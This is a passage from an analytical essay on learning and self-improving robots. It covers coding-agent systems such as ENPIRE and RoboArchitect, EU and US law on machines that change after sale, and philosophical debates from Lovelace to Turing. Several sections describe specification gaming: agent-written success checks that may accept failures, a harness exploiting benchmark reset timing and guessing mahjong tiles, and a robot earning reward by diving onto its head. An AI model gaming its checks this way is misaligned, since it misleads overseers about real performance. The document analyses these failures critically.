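The main tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, fitting graphics cards and cutting a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report a success rate of 99 per cent, but a run counted as a success if any of up to eight tries worked. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44 per cent of them would reach 99 per cent.

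Xiao and colleagues stress that the tries are not independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong. They count recovery as part of the skill. This is reasonable for a pin, which the robot can pull out and insert again, but less so for a zip tie that it has cut in the wrong place. The 99 per cent figure does not show how often the first try works.

The starting position also shortens the task. For pins, the reset routine picks up the pin and holds it above the hole, so the policy only has to do the last and hardest part.

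One agent with one robot took about five hours of research to solve the block task, and eight agents with eight robots took about two. For pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. These times do not appear to include the first stage. The larger fleet also used about three times as many robot-hours (16 instead of 5 for the block). Its agents spent more of their time reading one another's work, and their use of the language model grew faster than the number of robots.

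The researchers compared three coding agents on the block task: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. All three solved it in simulation, Codex and Claude Code in about two hours and Kimi Code in about four. On the physical robot, two of the three failed. In the simulator, the same push always has the same effect, so an agent can easily tell whether an edit helped. Real friction varies from one attempt to the next, so a good edit can look like a bad one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, a newsletter on AI research, calls ENPIRE a "crude self-improvement loop" and its examples "suggestive at best".

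### When an agent writes its own test

In ENPIRE, a coding agent wrote the software that determines whether the coding agents' later work counts as a success, so any error in that software becomes part of the goal. If the check for fastening a zip tie used only the camera above the table, a strap lying across the head of the tie might look as if it had gone through. Training would then favour policies that leave it there. The agent's check uses a second camera to prevent such mistakes.

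Repeated tries make a small error rate in the check matter more. If the check wrongly accepts 2 per cent of failures and the run ends at the first reported success, a policy that never succeeds will still pass about 15 per cent of runs of up to eight tries.

Xiao and colleagues tested the zip-tie check on separate recordings with known results, and the agent could not train on them or change how the score was calculated. Fixing the check before the second stage also prevents agents from making it more lenient when a task proves hard. But the agent was allowed to study its errors on the test recordings, so it could gradually fit the check to them. The recordings also contain only failures that people thought of staging, and a policy in training may produce others. Engineers noticed when Smith and colleagues' walking robot earned reward by diving onto its head, but nobody has to watch during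 ENPIRE's second stage. To catch an error of this kind there, people would need to judge a sample of the final attempts.

*Eureka* (2023), an earlier system, kept the two roles apart. A language model wrote several reward functions for training a simulated robot, and a separate fitness function, which the user supplied, scored the results. The model then received the best reward function and its score, and wrote new ones. A faulty reward function should therefore get a low score and be discarded. ENPIRE had a separate measure like this only in its kitchen simulations, where the simulator determined whether the robot had succeeded.

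A test written by people can also be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, a system that keeps any change that raises its score could drift further from what people want with every generation.

### RoboArchitect and the code around a frozen policy

ENPIRE's agents often changed a policy's weights by changing the code that trained it. In *RoboArchitect*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and had a coding agent rewrite the harness, the code that connects the policy to the robot. The first version of the harness only passes camera images to the policy and movements to the robot. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, studies recordings of the robot's attempts, looks for the causes of failure and edits the code. The new harness can use object detectors and other models, override the policy or move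 the arm directly. It replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same practice episodes. This happens at most five times, which takes less than six hours of the model's time and costs under $150 on average.

One policy kept pushing the robot's arm into a juice carton, because the camera image barely changed while the arm was stuck. The agent added code that compares the commanded movement with the actual one and lifts the arm when the two differ for too long. Another policy reached for where a coffee pot had stood during training, although a frying pan was now there. The new harness found the coffee pot and redirected the arm.

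Average success rose from 9.7 to 43.3 per cent in new scenes and from 12.7 to 40.2 per cent on new tasks, according to both the paper and the Czech news site Centrum.cz. The averages cover ten combinations of a policy and a benchmark, all in simulation. One benchmark gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The table shows four of the ten combinations.

| Policy and benchmark | Policy's training | New scenes (%) | New tasks (%) |
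|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Pro | similar scenes, objects in other places | 0.0 → 26.0 | 0.0 → 22.5 |
| SmolVLA on RoboCerebra | same benchmark | 20.0 → 49.3 | 26.0 → 80.0 |
| X-VLA on SimplerEnv WidowX | general robot data | 0.0 → 87.5 | 0.0 → 66.7 |
| RLDX-1 on RoboCasa-365 | same benchmark | 27.9 → 27.8 | 73.5 → 77.5 |
| Average of all ten | | 9.7 → 43.3 | 12.7 → 40.2 |

The policies scored so low at first largely because most of them faced conditions they had not trained for. On the WidowX arm, X-VLA kept the gripper fully open at every step, so the harness stopped using the policy and controlled the arm with its own code. It did the same with X-VLA on another benchmark. These two results show that a coding agent can write a good robot program, but not that it can get better results from a frozen policy. Without them, the averages still rise substantially, from about 11 to 37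 per cent and from about 16 to 33 per cent. When the researchers instead put one shared harness around versions of X-VLA trained for each benchmark, the average rose only from 45.9 to 47.0 per cent.

After a single revision, average success in new scenes was 21.4 per cent, about half the figure reached after repeated revision. But some of the agent's discoveries help more on the benchmark than they would in real use. RoboCerebra resets its scene every 150 steps, and one harness recorded this interval so that it could finish a movement before the reset. In another test, the robot had to pick a particular mahjong tile, and the harness tried one likely tile after another until the simulator ended the task. A person who had asked for that tile would probably count the wrong ones as mistakes.

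The agent also wrote code that lets the harness store the results of the robot's attempts and consult them for the next object. In one test, closing the gripper at 18 per cent of a carrot's height failed to lift it, while 45 per cent worked for both a carrot and an aubergine.

Wu, Huang and colleagues have not yet tried their harnesses on physical robots. *RESET* (2026) describes a related method that has been used on them. Its software rebuilds a scene in simulation from one real demonstration and improves the robot's program there. The final version then runs on four types of robot, three of which were not used in any demonstration.

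### Who modifies whom

ENPIRE's title uses the term "self-improvement", but the coding agent and the robot's policy are different pieces of software. Likewise, in RoboArchitect, Claude Opus 5 edits a harness that cannot edit Claude. For the robot, this is much like an update from an engineer. Wilkes's currency program modified itself in a stricter sense, because it replaced a number in its own instructions.

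*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains why the difference matters. A program that gets better at writing programs can use that skill to improve itself, but a policy that gets better at gripping does not get better at editing the script that trains it. ENPIRE connects the two skills only at the level of the whole system, which includes its agents, code and robots. If that whole system counts as the "self", then a factory whose engineers update its robots also modifies itself.

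A more informative test is whether one change makes the next one better. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly passes this test, since its gains tapered off when the original agent did all the editing. ENPIRE is a weaker example, in which later agents working on graphics cards used a summary of the pin experiments. In RoboArchitect, each new harness produces new evidence about what goes wrong, but the same model, with unchanged weights, makes every revision.

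| System | What the software can change | What decides whether a change is kept | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory) | any of its code | proof of higher utility | initial goal, axioms, hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's own code | a test that it can still edit code | benchmarks, selection rule, model weights |
| ENPIRE, second stage | training code and policies | success rate according to the agent-written check | goal, tasks, safety limits, hardware, agents' weights |
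| RoboArchitect | harness and its memory | higher score on practice episodes | tasks, scoring, robot policies, coding model's weights |

Agents helped people build ENPIRE's safety software in the first stage, but once it was finished, the agents could not move its boundaries. A robot that left the permitted area failed the attempt at once and had to reset. The gripper also had a force limit, so a bad contact would make it stall before it damaged anything.

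The agents had much more freedom on their computers. Each worked in a restricted software environment, but it could run commands there without asking for approval and had unrestricted internet access.

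## How product law treats machines that change after sale

Longcheer tested AGIBOT's robots before letting them join the tablet line, and relied on them staying the same afterwards. Product law similarly assumes that the product sold is the same as the one assessed. Before a machine is first sold in the European Union, its manufacturer must assess it against a list of safety requirements, declare that it complies and attach the CE mark. One assessment can cover thousands of machines of the same type, so the manufacturer must also keep production consistent.

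A learning machine can come to behave differently from the version that passed inspection and from other machines of the same type. An inspector who tested the two grippers before their first trial would have found them identical, but three trials later one gripped three times as hard as the other.

### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. (Some summaries give 14 January, the date given in the regulation before an official correction.) The regulation covers most machines with powered moving parts, including industrial robots, and has special rules for "self-evolving behaviour".

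The regulation does not define this term. It could cover only machines that keep learning after sale, or also those that use a network the manufacturer trained and then froze. Intertek (2025), a testing company, considers the regulation's meaning much broader than many engineers would assume. The question affects many robots, because most learned policies are frozen before they enter service.

The strictest assessment applies only when self-evolving software performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes near. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must then examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check the individual machine. If the software is built into a robot, this requirement covers only the safety system. A network that only determines how the robot grasps objects would normally fall outside the requirement, and the manufacturer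 can then usually assess the robot without a notified body.

Whoever does the assessment, the Machinery Regulation limits what a self-evolving machine may do:

- Its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The design must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
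- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the machine's intended evolution.

These rules allow the weights to change within fixed boundaries. For example, a manufacturer could let a gripper's w vary freely and add ordinary code that caps the force at 6. But boundaries are easier to set for some hazards than for others. The cap prevents the gripper from crushing a hand, but it still allows a force of 2, at which the gripper would drop a heavy box.

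### When a change makes a new product

The Machinery Regulation calls some later changes "substantial modifications". A change, physical or digital, counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It makes certain new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

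A person or company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new assessment. Private users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

A robot therefore does not become a new product by learning in ways its manufacturer planned, however much its behaviour changes. The rule assigns the new duties to a "natural or legal person", so it fits less well if a robot, which is neither, learns something dangerous that nobody planned. But the manufacturer should have prevented hazardous changes, so the legal fault probably lies in the original design.

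### The AI Act and the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act covers AI in general. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that they may learn and change during use. Because the definition says "may", a frozen network can also qualify. The quoted wording comes from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

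For high-risk systems that keep learning, the act requires developers to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a robot arm might wrongly rate dark parts as impossible to grip and stop trying to pick them up. It would then never collect the data needed to correct the mistake.

Under the act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives an exception for systems that continue to learn. Their changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The provider must describe the permitted changes in the technical documentation. It can hardly list every future weight, so in practice it would have to specify what may change, by how much, and how it will check the result.

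The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these provisions affect robots when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most of the act's requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should not have to assess the same machine separately under both laws, but the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

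The Digital Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over. They include the rule on feedback loops but not the article on changes determined in advance. This omission may make little practical difference, because the Machinery Regulation already excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. Unlike the AI Act, the exclusion does not require the manufacturer to have assessed those changes, but the separate rule on risk assessment imposes that duty for machinery.

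The amendment also clarifies that software used only to optimise performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. So a grasping network might count as a safety component if a bad grip could make the arm drop a heavy part on someone. But the AI Act treats a product's AI as high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment for safety reasons, so the high-risk rules probably would not cover an arm that its manufacturer may assess itself.

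### Change plans for American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out in more detail how to handle changes planned in advance. In 2022, Congress explicitly authorised it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

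For a gripper, such a plan might allow w to move between 1 and 6 if each new version first lifts 200 test objects without dropping any. The plan suits a network that engineers retrain every few months. It would be hard to apply to a robot that changes w after every grip, unless the robot could reliably test itself. The main difference from the Machinery Regulation is that the FDA reviews the plan before sale, whereas the manufacturer of an ordinary robot arm judges its own plan.

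### Liability for a product that keeps learning

In addition to safety law, which determines what a company may sell, liability law determines who pays if the product injures someone. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), holds manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not carelessness. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still apply to products already on the market by then.

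Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

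A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The Product Liability Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. "Control" covers changes that the manufacturer makes or authorises, and its ability to supply software updates. A manufacturer can have control even if it did not predict what the product would learn.

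A manufacturer of learning robots could still have a defence, because it is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It might argue that nobody could have predicted a particular learned movement. But the test is the general state of knowledge, and engineers know that learning robots find unwanted solutions, as Smith and colleagues' robot did when it dived onto its head. A court could reasonably conclude that the defect was the lack of a limit on learning, and that the manufacturer could have discovered it.

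Liability usually ends ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Substantially modifying the product starts a new period. The preamble from the Council of the European Union expressly includes modifications caused by continuous learning, so under these rules, unlike under the Machinery Regulation, learning itself can create a new product.

### A factory arm that learns a faster grasp

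Suppose a factory in the EU buys a robot arm in March 2027. The arm lifts 8-kilogram metal castings onto a conveyor, and its network keeps learning where to grip them and how fast to move. The manufacturer has assessed all grip points and all speeds up to 1 metre a second. By September, the arm has learned to hold castings near one end, which saves half a second per lift. A casting then slips and breaks a worker's foot.

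The manufacturer planned for the grip point to change, so the new grasp is not a substantial modification. In law, the arm is still the product sold in March, although it now holds castings differently. The Machinery Regulation also requires particular care to prevent a machine from dropping what it holds. If some of the permitted grips were unsafe, the manufacturer's assessment was probably inadequate from the start.

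Other changes to the same arm would have different results:

| Change after sale | Status under the Machinery Regulation | Who is probably liable as manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Arm learns a new grip within the assessed range | planned change, same product | original manufacturer |
| Factory staff teach it another grip within that range | planned change, same product | original manufacturer |
| A software fault lets learning raise the speed above 1 metre a second | breach of the limits on learning | original manufacturer |
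| Manufacturer later doubles the speed, which it had not planned, and the arm needs a new light barrier connected to its safety controls | substantial modification, new assessment | original manufacturer, for the modified arm |
| A contractor does the same without the manufacturer's consent | substantial modification, contractor becomes the manufacturer | contractor, if the injury comes from the change |

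The table leaves out a difficult case. Suppose the contractor replaces the weights with others that grip less reliably, but the arm needs no new guard. The change increases the risk but does not meet the third condition for a substantial modification. The Product Liability Directive uses the threshold in product safety law where one exists, so the contractor may not count as a manufacturer under either law. The original manufacturer could reply that it neither made nor authorised the change. The worker might then have to prove that the contractor was careless, even though no-fault liability is supposed to make such proof unnecessary.

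It may also be hard to prove which weights the arm was using when the casting slipped. The Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data about their decisions and keep it for a year, but this requirement does not cover an ordinary grasping network. Even where such records exist, the regulation limits their use to showing authorities that the machine complies, so an injured worker may not be able to rely on them. The Product Liability Directive partly makes up for this by allowing courts to order a company to disclose evidence and to presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

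### Matthias's responsibility gap

The worker may receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make blame harder to assign. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know enough about what is happening and have enough control over it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave in normal use. Responsibility passes to an operator who ignores the instructions.

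A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on experience gained after it leaves the manufacturer. Matthias concluded that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can in principle predict this behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. Society would therefore have to either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

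The strongest reply is that people choose to release a learning machine. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but he is still to blame because he chose to drink and then drive. The arm's manufacturer could not predict which casting would slip in September, but it could predict that an arm free to change its grip would sometimes choose a bad one. It could have excluded grips near the end, tested each new grasp or frozen the weights before sale. It also chose how much evidence to collect before releasing the arm.

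The reply is convincing when the manufacturer was careless. It is less convincing if the manufacturer tested the arm thoroughly, set sensible limits and had good reason to believe that the arm would injure fewer people than the machine it replaced. Releasing the arm was then the right decision, so it is hard to blame the manufacturer for it. Matthias's gap remains in such cases, but it also exists for machines that don't learn, since a properly inspected brake can fail without anyone having done wrong. Learning probably makes these cases more common and harder to distinguish from negligence, because investigators have to judge the manufacturer's limits and tests as well as the movement that caused the injury.

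Control over the release also depends on what each party knows. A factory can choose responsibly between a frozen arm and one that keeps learning only if it knows which it is buying, and companies such as Reimagine Robotics do not always explain what changes when their robots learn. If the manufacturer knows and the factory does not, it is mainly the manufacturer that chooses to expose workers to a changing machine.

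## Does a learning robot still follow a fixed program?

Legally, the factory arm that had learned a new grip by September was still the product its manufacturer sold in March. One could similarly argue that it was still running the same program, because its makers had written its learning rule. This argument is older than any of the robots described so far, and philosophers and engineers had worked out most of the points for and against it by 1964.

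### Lovelace, Samuel and Ziff on programmed machines

Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of the fixed-program idea in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark accurately describes a machine of this kind, which was to follow instructions on punched cards.

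Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers (draughts) program that improved with practice, took a similar view of machines that learn. In a September 1960 article, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

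In a 1962 essay quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021), Samuel imagined a machine that tests how well its current weights perform and alters them to perform better, entirely automatically. In the notation used for robots, this procedure is a fixed learning rule U that changes the parameters θ. Samuel accepted that a machine could get its weights from experience, but he did not think this gave it purposes of its own.

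In *The Feelings of Robots*, a short article from January 1959, the philosopher Paul Ziff drew the stronger conclusion that a robot's behaviour is no evidence that it feels anything, and that the only psychological truths to be found are about its makers. He argued that a robot's actions depend mainly on how people programmed it, and that they can program it to act in any way they like. For example, they could make it act tired after lifting a feather and fresh after lifting a ton.

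Several philosophers objected to Ziff's argument, including J. J. C. Smart, whose two-page reply, *Professor Ziff on robots*, appeared in the same journal three months later. But Okamoto (2018) points out in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate* that the argument does not depend on any particular technology, so better robots alone will not refute it.

Ziff was right that an engineer can produce the signs of experience without the experience. A new gripper with a weight of 5.25 written into it handles heavy boxes as if it had practised on them. An engineer could have written in robot B's weight too, but it came from the objects B had gripped, and a log of its trials would prove this.

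Evidence that a robot learns does not settle whether it has feelings. In *Mentality and Machines* (1971), the philosopher Keith Gunderson distinguished abilities that a program can supply, such as solving problems, from features such as feeling pain, which he thought resist programming. Gripping, walking and packing phones are abilities, so the fact that these robots learned them does not conflict with Ziff's doubts about feelings.

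### Wiener on machines that outplay their programmers

Samuel wrote his article in answer to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Four months earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) had written that people should entirely reject the mistaken popular belief that only what someone has put into a machine can come out of it.

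Wiener's main evidence was IBM's checkers machines. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed weights to features of a position, such as the pieces gained or lost, and makes the move with the highest total. A learning machine stops playing from time to time and reviews its past games to work out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play such machines were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them, and were therefore no longer under completely effective control.

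He conceded that the list of features the machine could consider was rigid, and that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But that understanding can come too late. In his example, a factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Despite the tone of their exchange, Samuel and Wiener both accepted that the programmer wrote the learning rule and that the machine could then beat the programmer. Samuel's point that a person wrote the rules does not answer Wiener's worry, because a machine can follow every rule and still do something their author would have stopped. The bottle factory, for example, could ruin its owner without having a will of its own.

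Wiener did sometimes write as if machines might have one. Vice quotes his 1949 warning that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". The word "defiance" suggests an opponent, and Samuel never accepted that view of machines. In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He preferred Wiener's 1952 statement that machines are dangerous because they embody human stupidity and shortcomings, and he thought this was still true of the much more complex computers of 1981.

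### Putnam's phonograph record

In *Robots*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964) discussed two arguments close to Samuel's and Ziff's. He was asking whether a robot could be conscious, but much of his reply concerns what it means to be programmed.

According to the phonograph-record argument, a robot only plays back behaviour, as a record plays back music, so the wit in any joke it tells is the programmer's. Putnam replied that this is true only of a robot whose brain is a library of routines that the programmer imagined in full detail. He then described a robot that starts out as helpless as a baby and grows up among people. When this robot invents a joke, the joke is new, and the programmer invented only the system that could one day produce jokes. The programmer may know every law that governs the robot and still predict its behaviour no better than a psychologist predicts a person's.

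Smith and colleagues' walking robot is a modest real example. The researchers built a system that could find gaits, but the ground determined which gait worked, and in deep bark it was a digging one.

The reprogramming argument is that a robot has no character of its own, because someone could reprogram it at any time to behave in the opposite way. Putnam imagined a surgeon who turns a criminal into a good citizen but leaves him able to learn, develop and perhaps return to crime. The patient is still a human being. Putnam argued that if a robot called Oscar has the same psychology as a human, people can reprogram it only to the extent that they can reprogram a human.

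This reply works for Oscar because Putnam stipulated that Oscar's psychology matches ours. Existing robots differ from us in that a fleet's central computer can replace a robot's weights in under a minute, and nobody can alter a person in a comparable way.

Replacing everything a robot has learned is much easier than changing one habit. An engineer can quickly restore an old file of weights, but to alter a single movement she usually has to retrain the network and risk damaging its other skills. Putnam made a related point against the philosopher Kurt Baier, who had argued that a robot could always be reprogrammed to treat a pleasant state as a painful one. Putnam replied that this may be impossible if the state involves the whole brain in a highly structured way.

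### A derivation of the fixed program

The best argument that a learning robot still follows a fixed program comes from Turing (1950), a critic of that idea. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, he noted that a learning machine seems paradoxical, because its rules should describe how it will react whatever its history, so it is hard to see how they could change. He accepted that the complete rules never change. Learning replaces only less ambitious rules that apply for a time. He compared the complete rules to the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while ordinary laws change.

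The argument can be written as a short derivation. Let θ₀ be the robot's starting parameters and let e₁, e₂ and so on be its experiences, each consisting of what it sensed, what it did and any reward it received. The learning rule U then gives

θ₁ = U(θ₀, e₁)

θ₂ = U(θ₁, e₂) = U(U(θ₀, e₁), e₂)

and so on. After n experiences, θₙ depends only on θ₀, U and the experiences. Substituting it into the policy a = π_θ(o) gives

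a = F(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, o)

where F is built from π, U and θ₀. All three were fixed before the robot started, so F never changes. Whatever happens to the robot changes only the inputs to F. A growing memory makes no difference, because the rule for writing and reading it is fixed too.

For the two grippers after three trials, F is the engineer's formula for the weight, 0.125t₁ + 0.25t₂ + 0.5t₃. If "program" means F, robots A and B ran the same program throughout and differed only in their inputs.

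The derivation is valid, and it has a practical use. Because F is fixed, an engineer can sometimes prove things about every possible history without knowing which objects the robots will meet. For example, if no object ever needs a force above 6, neither gripper's weight can exceed 6, since each update moves it part of the way towards a number no greater than 6. Such proofs are the best reason for insisting that a learning robot follows a fixed program. They are rarely possible for a policy with billions of weights, but a cap on force in the ordinary code around the policy gives the same kind of guarantee.

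But the derivation holds for every learner that a computer can run, and also for a robot that learns nothing. A scripted gripper that always squeezes with a force of 6 has the function F = 6, which is just as fixed. The existence of F therefore cannot show that a learned grasp is really scripted, or help anyone tell the two apart.

Whether F depends on the robot's history is nearly the right test for separating them, but it is too broad. A robot might stack identical boxes on a pallet, the first in the left corner and the second beside it. It responds differently to the second box because of what it did with the first, yet nobody would call this learning. The code contains the whole layout, and the robot's history supplies only a count. In the grippers, the code contains a way to find a force, and the objects supply the force. The difference is one of degree, and depends on how much of the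 behaviour an engineer could read in the code before anything had happened to the robot.

Even in a simple machine, specifying a function is not the same as specifying each of its results. A programmer who writes the multiplication routine for a cash register does not decide what anyone's shopping will cost. So a fixed F does not show that the programmer specified the robot's actions.

Large robot policies raise another difficulty, because nobody wrote their starting weights either. If θ₀ came from training on thousands of hours of recorded movements, a fixed F contains much that its designers did not specify. The designers could instead define F as starting from the random weights before training, and count the recordings as part of the history. They would then have specified a larger share of F, but F would determine less of what the robot does.

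### Four meanings of "designed"

When people say that a robot's behaviour was designed, they may mean that somebody wrote it down, that somebody foresaw it, that a reward chosen by the designers selected it, or that somebody can reset it. Four earlier cases show that a behaviour can be designed in one of these senses but not in another.

According to the project director, AGIBOT's robot was following its preset procedure when it put one tablet down on top of another. Someone had written the movement and no learning was involved, so Lovelace's phrase fits this robot exactly, but nobody had foreseen the result.

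Nobody wrote the gaits that Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot uses. An engineer with the robot's map of possible gaits could have foreseen the full range, but not which gait the robot would settle on after losing a leg.

Such foresight is less common than it seems. Turing answered Lovelace partly by saying that machines often surprised him. He thought people underrate such surprises because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. An article reprinted by Creative Computing (1977) similarly argued that someone programming a machine to learn can write general instructions for adaptive behaviour without being able to understand their effects after millions of operations.

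A reward can select behaviour that its designers neither wrote nor wanted. Smith and colleagues' robot dived onto its head because their first reward formula favoured this. The robot did follow its programmers' formula, as Samuel could have pointed out, but the formula did not express what they intended, so this is a poor case for his claim that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's. Wiener had described the same problem in a machine that learned to conduct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival.

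Finally, designers may be able to reset what a robot has learned, but being able to remove a skill does not mean they wrote it. After the arm in *DayDreamer* had learned to cope with sunlight, its engineers could have reloaded the weights from the previous evening. The arm would then have failed again in the same light, which is good evidence that its recovery depended on what it had learned since sunrise.

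| Behaviour | Written down | Foreseen | Selected by a chosen reward | Open to reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT's robot stacks two tablets | yes | no | no | yes |
| Six-legged robot walks after damage | no | only as one of about 13,000 gaits | yes, for speed in simulation | yes |
| Walking robot dives onto its head | no | no | yes | yes |
| Arm copes with sunlight | no | no | yes | yes |

Engineers could have reset all four robots, so the ability to reset a robot, like the existence of F, cannot distinguish learned behaviour from scripted behaviour. It does matter for control, because a company that can restore last week's weights can stop a bad habit from continuing if it notices in time.

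Much of the dispute between Samuel and Wiener also comes from these different meanings. Smith and colleagues' robot supports both Samuel's point that people choose what a machine learns from and how it learns, and Wiener's point that they may not foresee what it will then do.

### Learning rules that also change

The derivation treats the learning rule U as fixed, but some systems change parts of their own learning rule. In Irie and colleagues' self-referential matrix, the rows that determine the learning rate change along with the rest of the matrix. Wiener expected machines to go further. He ranked them by level, with a rigid policy at the bottom and a policy that improves with learning above it. He saw no level at which builders would have to stop.

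A defender of the fixed program can still find one in these cases by treating the adjustable parts of the learning rule as data that the program changes. If the learning rule has its own adjustable numbers φ, and a second rule V changes them, then θ and φ together change by a fixed combined rule. In the self-referential matrix, the fixed rule is the update formula. In Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which may rewrite any of its code, it is the way the hardware carries out instructions. Turing's comparison with the Constitution covers these cases too, since lawmakers can amend the Constitution only by following a procedure it contains.

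Some part of the system therefore always stays fixed, but knowing that part reveals less about the robot's behaviour each time the boundary moves. Two processors of the same model have the same instruction set, even if one controls a robot and the other calculates salaries. Someone who knows only the instruction set knows almost nothing about how either machine behaves.

The defender's best reply is that F also includes the robot's initial memory, which its designers put there. How much this matters depends on the learning rule. Suppose one gripper starts with a weight of 0 and another with a weight of 8, and both handle only objects that need a force of 6. After ten trials their weights are about 5.994 and 6.002. The designers' choice of starting weight now has almost no effect, although their choice of rule still does. In other systems the starting state has permanent effects, as when rows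 of the self-referential matrix start out identical.

### Randomness and the physical world

Many robots, including those that run VLAs, choose partly at random. Ordinary software produces its random numbers by calculation from a starting number called a seed, so F stays fixed if the seed counts as part of it. If the numbers come from physical noise, the robot's recorded observations and rewards no longer determine what it does. The formula then needs another input:

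a = F(e₁, …, eₙ, o, z)

where z stands for the random draws. F is still fixed, but two robots with the same program and the same experiences so far can now act differently.

Some writers have thought randomness essential. An essay published by The Great Ideas (2022) holds that robots differ in principle from programmed computers because they work through "flexible and random connections" and must be able to make errors that nobody can fully explain. Turing also thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine, but for a practical reason. When a machine is searching for a good solution among many, trying possibilities at random can be quicker than going through them in order.

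Turing's more modest view is better supported. A scripted robot that turns left or right based on physical noise is unpredictable but has learned nothing. The two grippers use no randomness, yet they learn to grip with different forces. Random choices help a learning robot try things it would otherwise miss, but it learns from the results of those trials.

The physical world is a more serious difficulty for the claim that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone put it in. A robot's next observation depends on its last action and on its surroundings:

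next observation = W(surroundings, action)

W stands for the effects of friction, light, gravity and other people. The robot's behaviour depends on both F and W, but the programmer wrote only F. Smith and colleagues could not have learned how a leg moves through bark just by reading their code.

Samuel's sentence is true if the bark counts as something that was put in, but it is then true of any machine with sensors. This reading also leaves open who put the bark in, and his next claim, that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, holds only if the programmer did. Lovelace's version is more careful because it refers to what people know how to order. The researchers knew how to order the robot to practise, but they did not order the digging gait, since they had no prior plan for one.

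A fixed-program theorist can still reasonably reply that if engineers can model W accurately, they can run F and W together and see what the robot will learn. In their simulator, As and colleagues did something similar when they varied the lamps. But the prediction is only as accurate as the model, and their experiments show how badly a policy can go wrong when the simulator is inaccurate.

### Genes and upbringing

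Turing suggested that programmers write a simple "child" program and educate it, instead of imitating an adult mind. He said an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experiences. In a robot, the state at birth corresponds to θ₀ and U, education to the tasks and corrections that people provide, and other experiences to whatever else happens to the robot.

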